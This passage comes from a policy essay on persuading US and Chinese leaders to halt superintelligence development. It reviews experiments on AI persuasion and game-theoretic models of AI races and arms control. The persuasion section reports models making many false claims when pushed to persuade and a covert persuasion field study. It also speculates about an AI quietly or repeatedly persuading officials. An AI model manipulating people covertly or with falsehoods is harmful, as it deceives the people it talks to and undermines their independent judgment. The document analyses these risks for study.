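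Smaller measures are closer to the Brazilian case. The early steps that MIRI imagines, such as direct channels between officials, require little of either country and do not make it give up a lead. Good evidence and a trusted messenger might be enough to get these steps adopted, although they would not restrain AI development.

In the Danish experiment, most councillors read the figures correctly when neutral labels kept them from knowing which side would benefit. This suggests one way to help officials judge unwelcome evidence more fairly. They could assess the results of safety tests before learning whether the systems were American or Chinese, and agree beforehand on what would count as an alarming result. This would work for test results but much less well for the general case against superintelligence, since anyone who reads that case can see which policy it supports.

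Advocates might also do better to brief experienced politicians privately before asking them to take a public position. A senator who has to defend her view at a televised hearing may prepare by looking for reasons to keep it. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the Danish researchers compared politicians who were asked to justify their answers in writing with politicians who were not, and did not compare private meetings with public ones.

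High stakes could make leaders more careful than the councillors, who had nothing to lose by misreading an invented table. A president who misreads a real warning about AI could face a catastrophe. But siding with her opponents would hurt her politically right away, while the catastrophe might be years away or never come, so the political damage could easily have more influence on how she reads the warning.

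## How persuasive AI systems are, and on whom

The mayors and councillors in those experiments listened to a talk or read fixed material. An AI system can also answer each objection as the listener raises it, at any hour and at very little cost. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change opinions, but almost all the participants were members of the public who were paid to take part.

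### What a short conversation can do

In a 2024 *Science* paper that raised expectations of AI persuasion, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Their belief weakened and was still weaker two months later. Other teams have since run similar trials, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average drop in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine of them. A drop of that size would move a typical believer past about a sixth of the others.

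*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on political opinions, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Participants who talked to GPT-4o retained 36 to 42 per cent of the change a month later.

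In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues studied voters in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron 2026) gives the results by country. Two months before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of television-style advertisements in earlier elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

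Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a smaller test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about that proposal than about Trump. A national leader's opinion of a rival power is probably more like a voter's opinion of Trump, which barely changed.

### Many facts, some of them false

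The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the British experiments, a model told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training on a huge body of text, affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching an early version of GPT-4o.

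The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. The accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to argue with information. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30 per cent of them were wrong. The false claims did not seem to cause the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, thinks a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

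Few survey participants check the claims, but a foreign ministry would. If its analysts found that six or seven of the 22 claims in a briefing were false, they would have good reason to reject the rest.

### Against champion debaters

A model that persuades better than an advertisement might still do worse than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. The study also included fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how many points each group moved people on a 100-point scale.

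| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Untrained members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A leader who reads a two-page summary between meetings limits the AI in much the same way.

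Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they suspected a partner of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The theory of persuasion showed that rational listeners who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones should hardly change their views, but these participants changed theirs a good deal.

Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty could easily take longer than this follow-up period, so a leader might need persuading many times.

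### Whether persuasiveness grows with capability

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In their first experiment, four models from 2025 raised support for an immigration measure by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

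The newer models' persuasiveness did not follow their general ability. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of them overall, although its score on a difficult test of expert knowledge was about twice that of a leading model from a few months earlier. In the British experiments, larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same post-training, but size had no reliable link to persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

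The importance of volume suggests that adding more claims may bring diminishing returns. In the debating experiments, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation when slowed down and 37 at full speed, and the difference added about 4 points to its persuasiveness. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4 points would take a total of about 110 claims in a fourteen-minute conversation, more than most readers could absorb. A more capable system might find better arguments rather than more, but these experiments cannot show how much that would add.

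### Persuasion in everyday use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the AI made its case. Velez and colleagues instead tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built an assistant resembling commercial ones and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

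The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Those who encountered it usually got a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

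An AI that tried to persuade a government by slipping arguments into its answers to officials' routine queries would face the same problem. It would probably do better to argue openly, although officials could then ask who had built it and why.

### Changing an opinion and changing a decision

In most of these experiments, participants only had to move a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants talked to the model about a petition and could then sign it with their name and email address. In the second of two studies, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

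The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Across the conditions in each study, the two effects were not significantly correlated, though with only 15 conditions in one study and 8 in the other, the comparison could have missed a modest link. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

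AI may be more useful for getting a sympathetic official to act than for persuading an opponent to do so. But experiments have tested only small actions. Signing a petition takes a minute, and in a test of charitable giving, participants could give away at most £1. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable four and a half months later. A president who halted a major AI project would give up a possible military lead, anger powerful companies and risk her career. No experiment has tested persuasion on people with nearly that much to lose.

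### Why leaders may be harder to move

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which AI tried to persuade ministers or senior security officials. The largest estimate from the British experiments on the public was a shift of 26.5 points in agreement. Agreement is not the same as probability, but as a crude calculation, a shift of that size would move the leader who sees a 0.2 chance of danger to about 0.47, still short of the 0.6 at which she would order a halt.

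Several things would probably make her shift smaller.

1. She has to take part. The researchers paid people for their attention, and the debating experiments' conversations typically lasted fourteen minutes. A leader's staff decide what reaches her, and she can end the conversation whenever she likes.
2. She knows more. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. Someone who has received intelligence briefings on China for years is far outside that range.
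3. She hears the other side. No one in these experiments rebutted the AI before participants gave their answers. A defence secretary who opposed a halt could ask another AI system for the best reply and put it on the president's desk the same afternoon.
4. She has taken a public position. The Danish councillors misread figures that contradicted their politics, and a leader who has promised to win the AI race has more to lose by changing her mind than they did.
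5. She has reasons to suspect the source. An American president would wonder who had trained a Chinese model that urged her to stop, and Chinese leaders would ask the same about an American one.

The evidence on whether suspicion protects people from AI persuasion is mixed. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still did. Doubts about a system's motives seem to matter more than the fact that it is a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists to people who held a common misconception, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that even a general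 warning beforehand gave people some protection. Intelligence services would probably give leaders much more specific warnings.

### Reasons to expect more from AI

Some leaders already ask AI for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often used it for a second opinion. When a leader asks her own assistant about AI policy, the assistant does not need to wait for an opening to discuss it, as the one in the field experiment did. She may also trust it more than a stranger's chatbot because it has been right about other things.

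AI persuasion over long relationships is almost untested. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a collection of conversations in which people repeatedly discussed the same topic with the same model over four weeks, but an adviser may work with a president for years. In the field experiment, quiet persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the assistant, although the difference could have been chance. The persuaders and listeners in the debating study were strangers, a limitation its researchers acknowledge. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that otherwise fades within months.

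Averages can also mislead when only a few people decide. Among participants in the debating experiments who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. If two hostile leaders each had an independent 48 per cent chance of switching, both would switch about 23 per cent of the time. That estimate is far too high for real leaders, but the chance is not negligible, and an AI could try more than once.

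The experiments also do not set a limit on later systems, and developers have already released more capable models than those tested. A future system might also do something other than converse more persuasively, such as find a flaw in a rival's safety method that the rival's own engineers could confirm, or design a way to inspect data centres without exposing military secrets.

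## When the rival's choice outweighs the danger

So far, the leader in the running example has decided alone, halting an AI project once she puts the danger at 0.6. But how much she gains from halting also depends on whether her rival halts. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how much of her reluctance to halt comes from the rival.

### The same race with and without danger

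Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. Their payoffs are invented numbers for how much each government values an outcome. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
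| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to both racing. Racing yields 5 instead of 4 against a restrained rival, and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, when joint restraint would have given them 4 each. Even if each state fully trusted the other to hold back, it would still do better by racing.

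Now suppose that if either state races, there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both with a payoff of −10. A state that races alone then gets 5 − 15*q* on average, and if both race, each gets 2 − 12*q*. A state that holds back while its rival races gets −10*q*, because the catastrophe harms it too. If both hold back, each still gets 4. With *q* at 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
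|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −2 |
| Race | 2 | −0.4 |

The danger has turned the game into a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race otherwise. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to chase a hare.

A leader does better under joint restraint than by racing alone only when *q* exceeds 1/15, or about 7 per cent. Below that point, she should race whatever her rival does, and evidence of danger has no effect on her decision.

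### How much trust a leader needs

When *q* is above 1/15, the leader's choice depends on the probability *p* she assigns to her rival holding back. The expected value of holding back is 4*p* − 10*q*(1 − *p*), and the expected value of racing is (5 − 15*q*)*p* + (2 − 12*q*)(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is greater than (2 − 2*q*)/(1 + 13*q*).

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Trust needed before holding back |
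|---|---|
| 0.05 | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |

A leader who is persuaded of the danger needs less trust that her rival will hold back, but she still needs some. Even if she puts the probability of catastrophe from a race at 0.9, she should race if she is certain that her rival will. The risk is the same either way, and racing leaves her better off in the one case in ten where catastrophe does not happen.

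This gives one explanation for the earlier threshold. A leader with these payoffs who refuses to halt until the danger reaches 0.6 is behaving as if her rival had only a one-in-eleven chance of holding back. If she came to believe the chance was even, she would halt at her original danger estimate of 0.2, without learning anything new about AI.

Persuading only one of the two leaders may achieve nothing. Suppose the American president thinks a race has a 0.5 probability of ending in catastrophe, and the Chinese leadership puts the probability at 0.05. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. If the president knows this, she should race too, even so, because her payoff is −4 if she races and −5 if she holds back.

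### When fear of the rival is strong

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied both games to relations between states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that states find it easier to cooperate when they can survive being cheated, and when they can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses the second point to explain why states that cannot see one another's intentions keep arming. Defensive and offensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's.

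In the example, the trust a leader needs depends on how bad she thinks being cheated would be. If she puts the danger at 0.2 and the value of being cheated at 0, she needs trust of 0.44. If she thought her country could largely catch up, so that being cheated was worth 1.5, she would need only 0.17. If she thought it would mean subjugation, worth −5, she would need 0.74.

So an advocate could argue that a state can survive falling behind. James Fearon, in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, supports this argument by doubting that AI could disarm a nuclear power, although he was not writing to promote a halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a state might need a very large lead to dominate others, and that rivals could shrink that lead by stealing the state's models or sabotaging its data centres.

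Warnings about how powerful AI will be can make a leader less willing to stop developing it. Suppose a briefing raises her estimate of the danger from 0.2 to 0.3, but also convinces her that a rival with superintelligence could subjugate her country. The trust she needs before she will stop then rises from 0.44 to 0.58.

### Which game the superpowers are playing

The main dispute in this literature is whether the danger is great enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman say it is. A superintelligence that could defeat any army, as supporters of racing assume, could also defeat the state that built it if that state lost control. It would give one country such an advantage only if it improved too fast for others to keep up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system might give the few people running it enough power for a coup.

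Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 when both race and 0 for the state that holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state needs only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself, which fits their view that monitoring could be far from perfect. But the threshold is that low because the payoff for joint restraint is so much larger than the others. They give reasons for a wide gap but do not estimate its size.

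In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. They say that a state concerned with its own survival would build. The answer would change if Washington put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, even if its view of the technology stayed the same.

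Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the payoff for racing together to 1, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They list five, and technical work on making AI follow its users' intentions would directly address only one of them. This step doesn't change the temptation to race alone.

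They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not dominate anyone, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in a narrow sense, because racing still has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore race. Restraint becomes worthwhile only when they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Even then, the state must see more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back. They caution readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not their size, but joint restraint ranks above racing alone only after this last change. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being valuable as well as racing being dangerous.

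Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for when joint restraint can last. In their model, two countries compete to develop AGI, and one of them is certain to succeed. The winner's payoff is *A* and the other's is *B*. Either country can accelerate by neglecting safety, and if either does, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff, before subtracting *c*. Joint restraint can last if this gain is smaller than *c*, but if it is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

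For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a careful country beats an accelerating rival one time in five. Accelerating then raises a country's expected payoff by 24, so countries that rate the harm of a catastrophe below 24 will accelerate. If they rate it at 48, each should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. At 96, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Each doubling of the perceived harm halves the threshold, but it never reaches zero.

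In the model, both countries see the same risks and rewards, so it leaves out the case in which only Washington is alarmed. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each side knows the other sees it too. This is a problem for the earlier suggestion that advocates should brief politicians in private, because a president's change of mind cannot reassure Beijing if Beijing has not heard about it.

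### Whether a state should ever stop alone

In the worked example, a state never gains by stopping alone when its rival is certain to race, because the danger is the same whether one state races or two. But two hurried projects might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the danger is 20% if only the rival races. A state that holds back gets a payoff of −2, and would do worse by racing if the danger when both race were above about 33%. A leader could therefore sensibly stop first if she thought her own project added more than about 13 percentage points to the danger. To persuade her, an advocate would need evidence about her own country's laboratories, not just evidence that AI is dangerous in general.

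Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions in which the danger alone is enough. They assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.
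- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed wins less reliably. If extinction is many times worse than victory is good, this seems to mean that rivals would hold back even without trusting each other.

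The promise depends on what a pause means. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, but in their formulas a paused state still has about an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival. That chance of a safe victory reduces the total danger from 15 per cent to about 12. A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning, so it would not reduce the danger. With the model's other assumptions unchanged, it would have no reason to stop alone, however terrible the catastrophe. The model also allows a state that is well ahead to pause while the one behind races to overtake it, which American officials would surely point out to anyone who asked them to stop first.

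In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give a different reason for slowing down first. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of the safety research. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

When the danger is low, the companies cannot keep to a safe pace. When it is moderate, they may race or advance together at the speed of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither side would gain by changing alone). The leading company does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, because nobody is in danger until the rival catches up and moves ahead of the safety research.

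These companies care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted the harm to society would find a safe pace easier to keep, and governments might be expected to count it. However, the leader's pause is temporary, and the safe pace lets AI advance as fast as safety research does, which could be very fast if that research moved quickly. The result therefore supports people who want a slower race more than it supports MIRI.

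### What rivals know about each other

States also choose how careful to be while they race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model this choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where each unit of safety reduces a state's performance by one unit. They usually find more danger in more decisive races, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely.

A state's choice of safety level also depends on its hostility to its rival, which ranges from 0 to 1 according to how much the state loses if the rival wins safely. In the most decisive version of the model, where each state knows the other's capability, the leading state's safety level is its lead divided by its hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.45 and hostility of 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its victory has an even chance of ending in disaster. Halving its hostility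 or doubling its lead would make it choose full safety. Convincing a government that it could live with a rival's success might therefore reduce the danger even if the race continued.

Learning how capable a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut corners to win when they discover they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead can decide it. Sarah Kreps's hope that a more open race would be more stable therefore depends on small leads not mattering much, but many advocates of racing believe the opposite about superintelligence.

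The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the effect of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". If Washington believed it was hopelessly behind, it might have given up the race and yielded to Soviet demands. The claim did persuade the US Air Force that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster, which Khrushchev would have wanted to avoid. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

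In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy about progress also weakens restraint. A company that can hide a new system before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, a long enough period of concealment can make a safe pace impossible to sustain. A government that accepts that the danger is real therefore still has a reason to worry about how soon it would discover cheating.

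### Leaders who would race anyway

Some leaders may doubt the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which shows how highly he values the prize but not how likely he thinks catastrophe is. A leader who deferred to experts would not get a clear answer. Roussel and colleagues justify their 15 per cent with surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, but they also say that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In the worked example, a leader who used 15 per cent would hold back if her trust in her rival was at least 0.58, while one who used 5 per cent would always race.

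Other leaders may accept that the risk is real but think their own side would handle it better. Suppose each leader puts the danger at 0.3 if the rival races alone, but at only 0.05 if her own country does. Racing alone is then worth 4.25 to her, which is more than the 4 she gets from joint restraint. Both leaders could agree that AI is dangerous while thinking of the other's laboratories, and both would race. More evidence about the dangers of AI might even encourage them to race, unless it came from their own laboratories.

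Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a related belief among the heads of American AI companies that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. This belief is mainly about who would use AI well, rather than who would avoid accidents. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race would undermine democracies' advantages in both, since a project built quickly and in secret would have less time for safety and would escape democratic control.

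A leader may also prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that a rival's safe victory is never worse than a disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, held the same view. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But a government that has spent decades preparing to fight a nuclear war rather than surrender may not agree.

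If the leader values a rival's safe victory at −12 and catastrophe still at −10, the trust she needs before holding back rises from 0.44 to 0.85 at a danger of 0.2, and from 0.13 to 0.52 at a danger of 0.5. She still prefers joint restraint to racing alone once the danger is above 1/15, because the rival does not win under joint restraint. She could therefore sincerely support a treaty but refuse to hold back until she was almost sure the other side would keep it.

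Evidence about the rival's plans might persuade such a leader more than further evidence about AI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, some American leaders may have too little trust in Chinese restraint, and an advocate could try to correct that. But the opportunity may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to start, which would justify the leader's distrust.

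## Why a convinced government may still be unable to stop

Suppose the American and Chinese governments have both been persuaded that a race could end in catastrophe, and each would hold back if it expected the other to. In the payoff model, the race is now a stag hunt, so each leader needs enough trust in her rival to hold back. That trust has to come from what the rival says, does or lets her inspect, not from more evidence about AI.

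### Promises that cost nothing

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a rival's promise of restraint may be worthless even when both sides would gain by keeping it. In his example, applied here to two states, each gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

Whether a state intends to hold back or race, it wants its rival to hold back. The rival's restraint raises the state's payoff from 0 to 9 if it holds back, and from 7 to 8 if it races. The state will therefore promise restraint in either case, so in Aumann's words an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

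Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this argument on students in Barcelona, who played similar games for small sums. Without messages, both players cooperated in 13 to 21 per cent of pairs, depending on the payoffs. When one player could first send a written message, both cooperated in 86 per cent. The senders could have lied, as Aumann's argument allows, but most meant what they wrote, and their partners believed them.

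In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, messages did not help players cooperate. Of the senders, 79 per cent promised to cooperate, but they kept only about one promise in ten. This suggests that governments have to be persuaded of the danger before they exchange promises, since a promise is believable only from someone who would want to keep it.

Two other results are less encouraging for diplomacy. Messages helped much less when senders had to choose their move before writing, and a government with a secret project already under way is in that position. In a separate experiment that Charness describes, both players sent messages, as governments do. They promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time but did so only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, players cooperated 19 per cent of the time.

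### When talk can stop a race

A few leaders determined to arm can cause an arms race that almost nobody wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two leaders who each know how costly arming would be for their own country but not for the other. Nearly all possible leaders would prefer that neither country armed, but a few would arm whatever the rival did.

Suppose each leader's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Being caught unarmed means a loss of 10, and arming when the rival does not brings a gain of only 0.08. One leader in a hundred then has a cost below 0.08 and will always arm. Leaders with slightly higher costs arm as a precaution against that 1 per cent, which raises the share who arm to about 2 per cent. This makes arming worthwhile for more leaders, so the share rises to 4 per cent, then 6, and so on until every leader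 arms.

Talk can interrupt this process. Before deciding whether to arm, each leader sends either a friendly message or a tough one. Leaders who would find arming expensive send friendly messages, and so do the most aggressive leaders, who hope to catch the rival unarmed. Those in between mainly want to match the rival, and they send tough messages.

If both leaders talk tough, each learns that the other is willing to cooperate, and neither arms. If only one talks tough, both arm. If both send friendly messages, a leader with high costs holds back, accepting some risk that the other is an aggressor. She can tolerate that risk because she knows she is not facing a tough talker, who might also have armed. With the numbers above, the chance that neither side arms rises from zero to about 65 per cent.

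Baliga and Sjöström's result depends on several conditions:

- The game must almost certainly be a stag hunt for both sides. Talk is useless if each is known to prefer arming whatever the other does.
- Leaders who would always arm must be very rare, which in the model requires the gain from arming alone to be small. In the example, this pattern of messages stops working once they make up more than about 8 per cent.
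- The uncertainty must be about what the rival wants. Talk cannot repair a faulty warning system or remove a large advantage from striking first.
- Both sides must expect the messages to mean something. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them.

Convincing both governments of the danger helps with the first two conditions, because it makes racing alone less attractive. But a leader who thinks she could control a superintelligence may still see an enormous gain in being the only one to have it. In the example, even a one-in-ten chance that she is such a leader would be too high for her rival to stop.

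Both sincere and insincere governments have proposed or agreed to arms limits. Britain wanted to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed a one-year "naval holiday", but Germany took a hard line and the race went ahead. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement, but the British could not easily assess his strength and thought trusting him was a chance worth taking.

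Tough statements can also be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models threatened states that can respond by arming, finding new allies or striking first. It finds that an adversary's statements can then affect how these states see its intentions, even when the adversary loses nothing by making them. So leaders need not ignore everything a rival says, but if an advocate obtains matching statements of concern from Washington and Beijing, a state that planned to cheat would sign them as readily as an honest one.

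### Promises that may not last

A government can make a promise sincerely and still have reason to break it later. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so they cannot bind themselves to one they may later gain by breaking. Fearon used this to help explain why states fight wars when a peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off.

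For example, two states share a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Next year one of them will have a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the other state, which will have to accept almost any demand. The rising state can promise to keep sharing the territory equally, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the weapon. The other state may therefore prefer to fight now, while fighting is still worth 40.

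The political scientist Kai Quek created a commitment problem in laboratory games. It sharply increased conflict, according to *Professor Kai Quek*, the University of Hong Kong's page on his research. Hiding information from the players made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

Even if the United States and China both sincerely agreed to halt AI development, either could later change its mind. Both would still have engineers who knew how to build frontier systems, and a later leader might decide that the technology had become safe enough for her country to win with. States usually try to deter cheating by threatening retaliation, but retaliation may come too late if the cheater gains a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States paused. If that is right, a president who stopped first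 would soon depend on Beijing's future intentions, even if its present ones were good.

### Showing good faith at a cost

A state can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an act it would not take unless it was sincere. Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he calls the process reassurance. A state that wants peace makes a concession that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make. If its rival reciprocates, both can make larger concessions.

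The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade western Europe would have been unlikely to give up so many soldiers merely to look friendly.

For AI, the signal might be closing a large data centre. That would do little harm to a government that meant to stop training frontier models anyway, but it could set a racing government back by months. Closing one old data centre would prove nothing, because a racing government could do the same without losing much ground. Closing most of its data centres would be convincing, but it could leave a sincere state far behind if its rival turned out to be racing. Kydd's method therefore works best when states can make concessions that are large enough to be informative but small enough to survive. If a few months' lead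 in AI could be decisive, such a concession may not exist.

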